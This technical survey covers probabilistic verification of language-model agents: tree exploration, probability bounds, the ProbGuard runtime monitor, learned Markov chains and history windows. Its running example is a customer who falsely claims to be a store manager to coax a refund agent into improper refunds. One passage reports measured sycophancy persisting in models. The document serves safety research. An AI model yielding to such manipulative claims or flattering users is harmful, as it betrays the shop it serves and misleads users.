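But the effective number of texts leaves out unlikely ones, and a text in which the model issues an improper refund may well be unlikely. It also covers only what the model writes, and customers can type or paste anything. Yang and colleagues found that inserting unexpected text into the context raises the branching factor again.

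### Exploring only the likely tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool that builds a tree of likely text from a short prompt. Each state in the tree is the text so far. At each state, LLMChecker adds the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or it has added k tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to a terminal state. The tree stops after L tokens.

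A separate program, such as a sentiment scorer or a counter of gendered words, gives each text a number. Storm then evaluates PCTL queries about those numbers. The approach relies on a few tokens having most of the probability, which Gross and colleagues tested on 153 prompts. In the Gemma models, the three most likely tokens had more than 90% of the probability on average, while in Llama 2 it was spread more widely.

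They tried six models, none with more than 7 billion parameters in name, and trees between 2 and 10 tokens deep. These are some of the results:

| Prompt | Query | Model | α | k | Depth | States | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player won because | text leans male | Mistral-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 255,085 | 0.0365 |
| The player won because | text leans male | Llama-2-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 188,108 | 0.0003 |
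| The player won because | text leans male | Gemma-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 94 | 0 |
| Lolita, light of my life, | text is close to the novel | Gemma-7B | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1,823 | 0.33 |
| Lolita, light of my life, | text is close to the novel | Gemma-2B | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1,843 | 0.06 |
| The exam was | sentiment is positive | Gemma-7B | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 185 | 0.10 |
| Our story | text stays easy to read | Gemma-2B | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 3,906 | 0.0158 |

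For five tokens of output from Mistral, the tool took more than six hours to generate the tree, and Storm took about seven more hours to build and check the model. The number of states also varies greatly between models. Gross and colleagues report that Gemma-7B produced no useful text for the first prompt, which explains its tiny tree and its probability of zero.

Storm's answers are exact for the tree but not for the language model, because the tree leaves out some of the model's probability. If each step leaves out 20%, only 0.8^5, or about 33%, is still in the tree after five tokens. The 0.0365 for Mistral is therefore a lower bound, and the true figure could be many times higher. In the reading test, where α is 0.6 and the tree is ten tokens deep, as little as 0.6% may remain. The low result there may be due more to the missing probability than to the quality of the writing.

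The effect was smaller in a test at depth 2. For Gemma-2B, lowering the cap from 32,000 tokens per step to 9 reduced the tree from 9,637 states to 499 and changed the answer from 0.005 to 0.004.

Gross and colleagues also replaced "player" in the prompt with near-synonyms. "Athlete" and "champ" led to male-leaning text much more often than "contestant" and "jock". Merging contexts that mean almost the same thing into one state can therefore introduce an error.

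Two other methods account for how the missing probability could affect the result. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of the harmful texts they find in a partly explored tree. The sum is a valid lower bound on the probability of harm whichever branches they explore, so they steer the search towards harmful text using a direction in the model's internal vectors. The method can show that a response is risky but not that it is safe.

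Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate an upper bound as well as a lower one by counting every unexplored branch first as a violation and then as acceptable. Their program always expands the most likely unfinished text and stops when none has a probability above a tolerance ε. This limits the computation, because fewer than 1/ε texts of any given length can have a probability above ε. With ε = 0.001 and responses of up to 32 tokens, the program never expands more than 32,000 texts.

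The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens. Each prompt took about two minutes on the two harder tasks. One of these was to complete a line of C or C++ code without a security flaw, and the test was whether the chance of an acceptable response was at least 90%. Depending on the model, the bounds were too wide to decide this for 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts.

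Longer responses make the bounds even wider. With a branching factor of 1.2, a typical text of 38 tokens has a probability below 0.001, so at this tolerance most longer responses would remain unresolved. A reply from the refund agent can be several hundred tokens long.

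## The view that a small model is enough for a chosen property

Supporters of small models start from cases like the refund rule, which depends only on whether the agent has verified the customer and issued the refund, not on the wording of its replies. A verifier needs the probability of one kind of event, so a state can leave out anything irrelevant to that event. Nearly all of the 10^(5.3 million) possible strings in a million-token window differ in ways that make no difference under the refund rule. The verifier can estimate the transition probabilities from records of the agent's runs, so the method works the same way for any model, without access to its weights. Agents also act through a limited set of tools, which usually keeps the list of relevant events short.

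A small model saves a lot of computation. LLMChecker took about thirteen hours to build and check a tree of five-token texts from Mistral. ProbGuard, a monitor for running agents, can look up a forecast for the rest of a task in under 50 milliseconds when its model has 32 states.

### Forecasting a violation from a few facts

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert first writes three predicates, which are true-or-false statements: "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for the time limit". An abstract state is one combination of truth values, so three predicates give at most eight states. The expert also rules out impossible combinations and transitions.

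The robot then performs the task many times. ProbGuard translates the record of each run into a sequence of abstract states and counts the transitions. In the example, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" lead to the stove being on, which gives a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every possible transition, a correction called Laplace smoothing, so that it does not treat a transition as impossible just because it never appears in the records.

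PRISM uses the resulting chain to calculate each state's probability of never reaching the unsafe state. During a run, ProbGuard identifies the current state and compares its probability of staying safe with a threshold θ. If the probability is below θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

One traffic rule in the evaluation gives a car ten seconds to move after a light turns green. ProbGuard pairs the chain with a countdown that updates ten times a second. The countdown has 103 states, including its idle and violation states, so the pairing can multiply the number of states in the chain by 103.

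Wang and colleagues tested the household version in a simulator with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, learning each task's chain from 30 runs.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
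| warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

A monitor that stopped runs at random would cut unsafe runs and completed tasks by the same proportion. At θ = 0.5, ProbGuard cut unsafe runs by 47% and completed tasks by 31%, so its forecasts separate dangerous runs from harmless ones only moderately well. At θ = 0.9, it cut unsafe runs by 94% and completed tasks by 82%. Warnings worked much better, cutting unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by 20%, presumably because the agent could correct its plan and carry on.

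The second test used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, at θ = 0.7, but at that setting ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

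Thirty runs are very few for estimating the rate of a rare event. Suppose we learn the four-state refund chain from 30 conversations, and the true rate of improper refunds is 2%. There is a 55% chance that none of the 30 contains an improper refund. In that case, all 30 conversations leave the start through verification, and smoothing changes the counts from 30 and 0 to 31 and 1. The forecast rate of improper refunds is then 1/32, or 3.1%, the same as for an agent that never issues one.

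Wang and colleagues calculate that 185 to 1,016 runs would guarantee a forecast within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence, for the properties ProbGuard checks while an agent is running. A standard bound also gives 185 for estimating the failure rate by counting failures in independent runs, without a chain. With that many runs, the chain therefore does not improve the estimate of the overall failure rate, but it does give a forecast in the middle of a run. An error of 0.1 is five times the refund agent's failure rate. Estimating that rate to within 0.01 by counting failures would take about 18,500 runs.

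The guarantee also assumes that the abstract states form a Markov chain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that delayed effects could break this assumption and that their bounds do not cover the resulting error.

### Learning the states from the records

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, which finds the states itself and then tests whether a Markov chain fits. To find the states, it describes each step of a run by features such as the type of tool, an error code or whether the step is a retry, and then groups similar steps. The clustering algorithm starts with every step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the spread within groups. TraceToChain chooses the number of groups that puts steps closest to their own group relative to the next nearest one.

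Each group becomes a state. Two further states, success and failure, are absorbing. TraceToChain counts the transitions and adds one to each count, as ProbGuard does. It then calculates R(d), the probability that the agent succeeds within d steps:

R(d) = s (I − Q^d) (I − Q)^−1 r.

Q is the matrix of probabilities of moving between the intermediate states, r lists each state's probability of moving directly to success, s picks out the starting state, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose there is only one intermediate state, and at each step the agent succeeds with probability 0.10, fails with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays there. The probability of success within d steps is then (0.10 / 0.15) × (1 − 0.85^d). This is 0.37 for 5 steps and 0.54 for 10, and the probability of eventual success is 0.67.

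TraceToChain accepts the chain only if it passes two tests. The first compares it with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states. A second-order chain always fits the data at least as well because it has more parameters, so the test uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which charges for them:

Δ = 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁).

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of free parameters in the two chains, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-probabilities they assign to the data. The first-order chain passes if Δ is positive. With five intermediate states and two outcomes, the first-order chain has 30 free parameters and the second-order chain has 150. The second-order chain is therefore preferred only if it improves the log-probability by more than 120.

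The second test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, compares the number of steps that successful runs take in the records with the number that the chain predicts. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the chain passes if a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than 5% of the time.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* checks its two tests on artificial data. Both accepted a first-order model for all 30 sets of runs generated by a first-order chain. For 15 sets from a second-order chain, the AIC test rejected the first-order model every time, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test never did. A chain can therefore predict when runs succeed and still be wrong about how one step leads to the next.

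The main evaluation covers seven agent frameworks, with 200 runs of each for fitting and 200 for testing. All seven fits passed. The largest gap between predicted and observed R(d) was 0.053, and the median across frameworks was 0.048. A success rate near one half measured on 200 runs has a standard error of about 0.035, so sampling alone could produce gaps of this size.

These runs did not come from real agents. For each framework, a program generated them from an absorbing Markov chain, whose structure imitated a public catalogue of agent failures, and added noise to the features. The evaluation therefore shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain from runs that a chain generated. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* acknowledges this limitation. It leaves the raw runs of τ-bench and SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software, for later work because using them requires stable definitions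 of each step's features.

### Automata from real agents

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) use twelve public datasets of 184 to 8,337 runs each, mostly from language-model agents. They label every message with an activity, such as the name of the tool the agent called. They arrange the runs in a tree, where runs that begin the same way share a path, and then merge all points that follow the same activity. The resulting model has one state per activity plus a start state, so each state records only the most recent activity.

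The automata have between 7 and 43 states. On average, they replayed at least 99.7% of the steps in runs that Cho and colleagues held back. They also rejected all random sequences of activities and at least 99.9% of shuffled real ones in the datasets tested, so the high replay scores do not come from accepting every sequence.

Cho and colleagues also used the automata to predict the next activity. They measured the error in bits, where zero means the prediction is always certain and right. On five datasets, predicting from overall frequencies gave an average error of 2.44 bits. Knowing the last activity reduced it to 0.93, and knowing the last seven reduced it to 0.73. In a separate test, they gave GPT-4.1-mini the automaton's predictions as context. On all eight datasets, it chose the correct next activity more often with these predictions than with summaries of successful runs. On WebArena,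 a web-browsing benchmark, its accuracy was 81.2% with the automaton and 65.5% with the summaries.

To predict whether a run would fail, they trained a classifier on features from each state, including how often the agent visited it, how long its messages were and how often errors occurred. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen successful run, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

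| Dataset | Task | Runs | States | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | web browsing | 8,337 | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | agent safety | 1,000 | 15 | 0.894 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 2,000 | 25 | 0.799 |
| τ²-bench retail | customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 0.779 |
| SWE-smith | coding | 500 | 10 | 0.703 |

Much of this accuracy comes from the features that Cho and colleagues attach to the states. On SWE-agent, they also fitted one Markov chain to successful runs and another to failed runs, then checked which chain gave a new run the higher probability. This method scored only 0.626, compared with 0.813 for the richer features.

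These automata also could not check the refund rule as they stand. After a customer message, the automaton is in the same state whether or not the agent verified the customer earlier. We could pair it with a record of verification, but we would then have to recount the transitions separately for verified and unverified customers. Otherwise, the model would give both groups the same chance of a refund.

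### Enforcing the Markov property, or assuming it

An engineer can also make the Markov property true by design. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, start from an MDP of the environment. In each state, a program gives the language model a fresh prompt describing only that state, and the model replies with an action. The model has no access to earlier steps, so its choice can depend only on the present state. The program then adds the states that this action can lead to and repeats the process until no new states appear. The model checker Storm checks the resulting chain exactly.

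One environment is a frozen lake with 16 cells, where the agent has to reach a goal without falling through a hole. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction only about a third of the time. These are some of the results for five small open models:

| Environment | Bad outcome | Model | Reachable states | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | falls into water | Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 0.97 |
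| Frozen lake | falls into water | Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake | falls into water | Mistral 7B | 4 | 0 |
| Taxi | runs out of fuel | Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 1 |
| Taxi | runs out of fuel | Gemma 3 4B | 11 | 0 |
| Stock trading | goes bankrupt | Llama 3.2 3B | 691 | 0.15 |
| Stock trading | goes bankrupt | Gemma 3 4B | 94 | 0 |

A conventional reinforcement-learning agent fell into the water with probability 0.18. Mistral never falls in, but its perfect score on the lake is misleading because it never reaches the goal. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, which is exactly what results if it always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top row. Checking only a safety property would not distinguish this from good behaviour.

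The results are exact, but only for the agent that Gross and colleagues checked. They fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply, but a different seed could lead to different actions. Querying the models took most of the time. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B took more than four hours on the 17 states of the lake and did not finish the stock-trading task within the five-hour limit.

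With the same design, the refund agent's model would receive only a short form at each turn, containing the verification status and the customer's latest request. It could not refer back to the customer's earlier messages. Many deployed agents need to do that, so the design suits tasks where a short description contains everything the agent should use.

Other work assumes the Markov property. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a language model writes code and a formal verifier checks it. The process has four stages: generating the code, compiling it, finding the invariants (conditions that stay true throughout a loop in the code) and proving correctness with a solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the model tries the same stage again. Each stage therefore takes 1/δ attempts on average, and the whole process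 takes 4/δ, or 8 when δ = 0.5.

This result depends on the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Dantas and colleagues support the assumption by noting that transformers generate text token by token within a limited window. That makes the sequence of window contents a Markov chain, but its states include earlier failed attempts and error messages, which their five-state chain leaves out. They also cite success rates of 0.36 to 0.88 from other studies, but most of these are for first or single attempts, so they give little indication of how likely a second attempt is to succeed after a failure.

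Differences in difficulty alone can make the formula wrong. Suppose δ is 0.9 for half of the programs and 0.1 for the other half. The average δ is 0.5, for which the formula gives 8 attempts. But the easy programs take 4.4 attempts on average and the hard ones take 40, so the true average is 22.

Dantas and colleagues report that the results of more than 90,000 trials closely match the formula. Each trial added four random numbers drawn from the geometric distribution, which the theory already assumes for waiting times. The trials did not use a language model, so the match confirms the arithmetic but does not test that assumption.

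The proposed bound for setting time limits also contains a mistake. It limits the probability of needing more than k attempts to a constant times (1 − δ)^k, but with four stages in a row it needs an extra factor that grows with k. For δ = 0.5 and k = 20, the proposed bound is about 1 in 131,000, while the chain's true probability is about 1 in 780.

For models whose performance drifts, they suggest monitoring the success rate and resetting the context when it falls. A reset removes earlier failures from the context window, so resetting before every attempt would partly enforce the independence that the formula assumes.

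### What a test of memory can detect

A first-order chain may well fail the AIC test on real runs. Cho and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in SWE-agent's next activity at 1.06 bits given the last activity, 0.80 bits given the last two, and 0.79 bits given the last three. Knowing the second activity back therefore removes about a quarter of the remaining uncertainty, and knowing the third removes almost none. With 2,000 runs averaging 87 steps, a gain of 0.26 bits per step improves the log-probability by about 31,000. A second-order chain over 24 activities has about 12,700 extra parameters, so by this rough calculation it would have a much lower AIC.

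A failure like this shows that the states leave out something recent, so an engineer can split them and try again. A pass is much weaker evidence. If dependence is mild or the sample is small, the improvement in fit may be too small to justify the extra parameters. A second-order test also cannot rule out an effect from 50 steps back. Testing that directly with five states would need a row for each of 5^50, or about 10^35, possible histories.

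Some dependence is invisible to a test of any order. Suppose one customer in ten opens the conversation by claiming to be a store manager, and the refund agent gives this claim some weight for the rest of the conversation. The probabilities of leaving the start state might then be:

| Customer | to start | to verified | to refunded improperly | improper refund eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claims to be a manager | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
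| makes no such claim | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| all customers together | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last row is the start row of the original four-state table. Both kinds of customer stay at the start with probability 0.50, so the time already spent there does not help predict which kind the agent is dealing with. The recorded sequence of states is exactly a Markov chain, and it would pass a correct test of any order, however many conversations we collected. The same would be true if the claim were in a file that the agent reads.

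The computed 2% is correct as long as one customer in ten makes the claim. If customers learn that the claim works and all start making it, the rate rises to 20%. To predict this, a tester has to suspect that such claims matter and count transitions separately for customers who make them.

Repeated runs can show that a small model is missing something, even when the tester has no specific suspicion. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes comparing how often several attempts at the same task all succeed with how often they would if the attempts were independent. The same comparison works for failures. If we run each conversation twice with the same opening, both runs end in an improper refund 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.04% for independent runs. Seeing ten such pairs would take about 2,500 repeated conversations, and the tester would still have to find out what the pairs have in common.

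## How much of the past a history window must keep

A customer's claim to be the store manager can affect the refund agent much later in the conversation, because the words stay in the context window. The four-state chain does not record them. One remedy is a history window, which uses the last m steps of the run as the state and so requires no guess about which words matter. If m equals the length of the context window, this is the exact window chain with all its states. Shortening the history window by one step divides the number of states by the number of possible events in a step, so for verification, m should be as small as possible.

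The three views differ on how small the window length m can be. In prediction theory, a short window can achieve a small average error. Control theory has a guarantee that holds for every history, but only for systems that gradually forget their past.

### A short window predicts well on average

*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) compares two predictors of the next symbol in a sequence. Both use the true probabilities, but one uses the whole past and the other only the last ℓ symbols. Error is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the next symbol's probability given the full past to its probability given the last ℓ symbols. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

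Their bound depends on one property of the sequence, the mutual information I between past and future. This is the amount by which knowledge of the entire past reduces uncertainty about the entire future. On average over time,

KL error of the best model of order ℓ ≤ I / ℓ.

The proof takes a block of ℓ consecutive symbols. At each position, the short window's error equals the information that the next symbol carries about the text outside the window, given the text inside it. The window contains everything since the block began, so this error is at most the information that the symbol adds about the text before the block. Summed over the block, these amounts equal the information that the whole block carries about the earlier text, which is at most I. The ℓ errors therefore total at most I. Intuitively, a symbol that the short window predicts badly reveals something about the distant past,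 and the window then includes that symbol when predicting the next ones.

Suppose a source emits 100 random bits, repeats the first 10, and then starts again with new random bits. Predicting a repeated bit requires looking back exactly 100 places. A predictor with a window of 99 bits must guess all ten repeated bits, so it loses 10 bits of information in every 110 symbols, or 0.091 per symbol. Past and future share 9.09 bits on average over the cycle, so the theorem's bound for this window is 9.09/99, or 0.092 bits per symbol, which is almost exactly the actual loss.

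A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a Markov chain whose states are not visible and which emits a visible symbol at each step. With n hidden states, I is at most ln n, because the past can affect the future only through the present hidden state. A window of (ln n)/ε symbols then keeps the average error below ε, even if the HMM never forgets where it started. With 1,024 hidden states, ln n is 6.93 nats, so a window of about 70 symbols keeps the average error below 0.1 nats.

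Sharan and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, no shorter window is enough for every HMM. Their example is an HMM that moves round a fixed cycle of n states, each of which outputs a bit with a slight bias towards 0 or 1. A short stretch of these bits resembles many parts of the cycle, so it is not enough to identify the current position.

There are 100,000^70, or 10^350, possible windows of seventy symbols over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The HMM itself has 1,024 states and about 100 million probabilities, so a model checker could work with it directly if someone knew it. Under a conjecture about the difficulty of certain random constraint problems, Sharan and colleagues show that, in general, algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the vocabulary size can learn to predict well only from a number of observations that grows, like the table, exponentially in (ln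 n)/ε.

A small I does not guarantee a small exact model either. They note that for some processes, the shortest summary that captures all of the past's influence on the future is exponentially longer than I.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose the refund agent decides at one token in a 1,000-token conversation, after the manager claim has left the history window. As before, one customer in ten makes the claim. The true probability of an improper refund is 0.20 for those customers and 0 for the rest, while the best window model gives 0.02 for everyone. Its KL error at the decision is 0.298 nats for claimants and 0.020 for the others, or 0.048 on average. Spread over 1,000 tokens, this is about 0.00005 nats per token, about 2,000 times smaller than the target of 0.1 in the example above. A model could therefore meet that target while understating the risk from claimants by a factor of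 ten.

The theorem also assumes that all sequences come from one fixed source. Customers who choose each message to try to get a refund can produce histories that are very rare in that source, and the average gives them almost no weight.

Even for ordinary customers, 0.1 nats is a loose standard. A KL error of ε limits the average total variation distance to √(ε/2), which is 0.22 here, about 22 times the 0.01 probability of an improper refund in the start row of the refund chain. To bring the distance below 0.01 for the HMM with 1,024 states, the theorem requires a window of about 34,700 symbols. KL errors also add up along a run. After 20 tokens at 0.1 nats each, the limit on the distance between the true and modelled texts is 1, the largest possible value, so it gives no guarantee.

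Sharan and colleagues doubt that average error is the right measure for tasks such as language, because their result shows that a fixed-order Markov model can score well on it while ignoring long-range structure. They suggest scoring predictions only at selected steps or giving more weight to uncommon symbols, although they think their proof might extend to these measures too. For financial prediction, however, they consider average error meaningful and the theorem very good news. A verifier of the refund agent could follow the first suggestion and measure error only at the steps where the agent can call the refund tool.

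### How much information past and future text share

The theorem guarantees a short window only if I is small, and for written language it does not seem to be. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how well four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters predicted the next token of real English text as the context grew. The predictions kept improving up to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, so the models were using more than the last few hundred tokens. The improvement seemed to level off for poems but continued for web pages and Wikipedia.

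The gain from longer context is again uneven across tokens, with distant text making a large difference to some and little difference to most. As the context grew, a rising share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable. Scheibner and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in average uncertainty to these tokens and the other half to a slow improvement across the rest.

In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) used four models with up to 70 billion parameters to estimate how much information C bytes of text share with the next C bytes. In long documents this amount grows as C^β, with β between 0 and 1, and the pattern looks the same at every scale they measured. If this growth continues indefinitely, I, the total information the past shares with the future, is infinite, and no Markov chain of finite order can describe the source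 exactly. The estimates come from the models' predictions, which Lufkin and colleagues treat as a proxy for the true information.

A longer window still reduces the error, but slowly. Under their formulas, the error of a window of length ℓ falls as ℓ^(β−1), and they cite earlier estimates of β between 0.57 and 0.76. At those values, cutting the error to a tenth would take a window between 200 and 15,000 times as long. If I were constant, a window ten times as long would be enough.

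These figures are for human writing. In text that a transformer generates, the past affects the future only through the K tokens in the context window, so I is finite and at most K ln T. For a million tokens and a vocabulary of 200,000, that is 12.2 million nats. With I at that limit, the theorem gives a window of 122 million tokens for an error of 0.1 nats, although a window of one million has no error. The theorem would be useful here only if I, measured on the agent's own runs, turned out to be much smaller.

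### Windows for decisions with hidden information

Safety questions often involve choices as well as predictions. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the decision-maker receives an observation after each action but cannot see the state. A customer of the refund agent faces a POMDP in which the customer's messages are the actions, the replies are the observations, and the hidden state is everything in the agent's context, including the shop's instructions and the results of tool calls. A verifier would have to solve this POMDP to find the highest probability of an improper refund that any customer who sees only the replies could achieve.

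The exact method tracks a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, replace the exact belief with one computed from the last N actions and observations, starting from a fixed guess about what came before. If there are finitely many possible actions and observations, there are also finitely many such beliefs, and ordinary MDP methods can find the best policy.

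A history window works if the initial belief soon stops mattering. A system has filter stability if two observers with different initial beliefs move closer to agreement as they see the same actions and observations. Kara and Yüksel say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to prove an explicit rate at which the loss from using a window shrinks as the window grows.

Their condition for exponentially fast forgetting uses the Dobrushin coefficient δ, which measures overlap between the rows of a probability table. For two rows, we add up the smaller of the two entries in each column. The coefficient is the lowest total over all pairs of rows. It is 1 if all rows are the same and 0 if some pair has no possible outcome in common. The expected distance between the two beliefs shrinks at every step if

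(1 − δ(T)) × (2 − δ(Q)) < 1,

where T is the table of transitions, taken for the action with the least overlap, and Q is the table of observation probabilities. In an example that Kara and Yüksel work out, a three-state table has δ = 1/4, so δ(Q) would have to be above 2/3.

The four-state refund chain does not meet this condition. The rows for a proper and an improper refund have no next state in common, so δ(T) is 0 and the product is at least 1, whatever the observations are. The condition also fails for any model with two outcomes that a run can never leave. Beliefs may still converge in such a model, for example if the observations reveal the outcome, but this result does not guarantee it.

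Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs*, distinguish filter stability on average over observation sequences, which limits the expected loss, from filter stability along every sequence, which limits the loss uniformly. They prove the second kind for systems whose transitions mix strongly enough. A safety claim about an adversarial customer needs stability along every sequence, because the adversary can steer towards the sequences where forgetting is slowest.

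*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses a worst-case condition of this sort. When any two histories are followed by the same action and observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink to at most 1 − ρ times its previous value. The paper proves that this holds with ρ = Sαβ if each of the S hidden states leads to every other in one step with probability at least α, and every observation has probability at least β in every hidden state.

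Their finite model is an MDP whose states are windows of up to m observations and the actions between them. Its transition probabilities differ from those given the full history by at most (1 − ρ)^(m−1), whatever the history was. This limit applies at every step, including the rare ones that an average would hide. The policy they compute from the window MDP then falls short of the best policy with unlimited memory by at most

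4(1 − ρ)^(m−1) / (1 − γ)²,

plus an error from estimating the probabilities. The discount factor γ makes each later reward count for less, and each reward lies between −1 and 1.

With ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, total reward can range from −10 to 10, and limiting the loss to 1 requires a window of length m = 58. With two possible actions and two possible observations, there are 2^115 such windows, or about 4 × 10^34. Estimating the table is harder still, because the proved data requirement grows as (A/β)^(2m), where A is the number of actions. In this example, it exceeds 10^69 steps.

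The formula also has no finite value at γ = 1, and the query about an improper refund is undiscounted (γ = 1) because a refund in the fiftieth exchange is as bad as one in the first. We could read γ as the probability that the conversation continues after each step, but then the result covers only conversations that are equally likely to end after every step.

Jordan and Kamgarpour tested their method on a small problem with two hidden states, using windows of one to five observations. With enough data, the learned policies approached the best value for each window length, and that value rose with the length. Their formula gives ρ = 0.0025 for this problem, so at γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require a window of about 2,400 observations.

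### A model that can quote its first instruction

Jordan and Kamgarpour remark that without forgetting, a guarantee for finite windows "seems hopeless", because important information could lie arbitrarily far back. For example, a transformer does not forget if it can repeat the first line of its context on request.

Suppose a conversation opens with one of two code words, "blue" or "green". The next 1,000 steps are the same in both versions, and then the customer asks for the code word. If the model answers correctly 99% of the time, the probability of "blue" is 0.99 in one version and at most 0.01 in the other. A model with a window of 1,000 steps assigns "blue" the same probability in both versions, so that probability is off by at least 0.49 in one of them. For the guarantee to hold, (1 − ρ)^999 must be at least 0.49, so ρ is at most 0.0007. If the model can recall the word equally well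 after 100,000 steps, ρ is at most 0.000007. With ρ at this limit and γ = 0.9, the formula requires a window more than eight times the distance over which the model can recall the word.

The assumptions behind ρ also fail, because a context that contains the first instruction cannot become one without it in a single step. The proof would also work with a minimum probability over several steps, but a transformer satisfies that condition only after its entire context window has been replaced. By then the smallest probability is at most 1 in T^K, and the exact window chain is available anyway.

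Li and Cotterell's logic for transformers can also express conditions that a fixed history window can't always check, because "at some earlier position" has no limit on distance. Under the refund rule, for example, a window of 50 exchanges loses an identity check that took place 51 exchanges ago, while the *verified* state in the four-state chain records it indefinitely. Recording whether one event has happened at most doubles the number of states, however long ago the event was. But an engineer has to decide in advance which events to record, and a history window was attractive because it avoided that decision.

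Filter stability is a demanding condition because it must hold for every action, including a request to quote the first line. In ordinary conversation, the influence of old text might still fade quickly.

### How long a behaviour persists in conversation

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured this for three behaviours: wrong answers to factual questions, refusals of harmful or sensitive requests, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to the user's attitude. One sycophancy test has a hesitant user offer the correct answer, and the other has a confident user offer a wrong one.

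The study built 100 conversations of 20 turns for each of three open models and six sets of questions. Each question followed one with similar content. A program searched every answer for telltale phrases or the correct answer, and a manual check of 900 answers found 6.5% of the labels wrong. The study then fitted a two-state Markov chain, with one state for turns that show the behaviour and one for turns that do not.

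The trace of the table, the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, summarises the result. It is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference and 2 if the behaviour never changes. Subtracting 1 gives the difference between the probability of the behaviour after a turn that showed it and its probability after a turn that did not.

| Behaviour (question set) | Chance if it occurred last turn | Chance if it did not | Trace | Trace with shuffled topics |
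|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong answer (Natural Questions) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| wrong answer (TriviaQA) | 0.44 | 0.32 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 1.09 |
| refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 0.89 | 0.30 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| sycophancy (hesitant user) | 0.55 | 0.23 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| sycophancy (confident user) | 0.25 | 0.11 | 1.14 | 1.06 |

These figures are averages over the three open models. Simhi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on factual questions and sycophancy, and found traces from 0.99 to 1.40. They left out refusals because the providers' filters would have interfered.

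In a two-state chain, the influence of the starting state shrinks at every turn by a constant factor, the transition matrix's trace minus 1. Even when this factor is 0.59, its highest value, only 7% of the influence remains after five turns and 0.5% after ten. If the chain were accurate, a window of a few turns would be enough.

The chain is not quite accurate. Simhi and colleagues compared the chance of the behaviour after an unbroken streak with the chance when only the earliest turn of the streak differed. Turns two and three back still had an effect, though a much smaller one than the last turn. The analysis stopped at three turns, so it cannot show whether a turn fifteen back has any effect.

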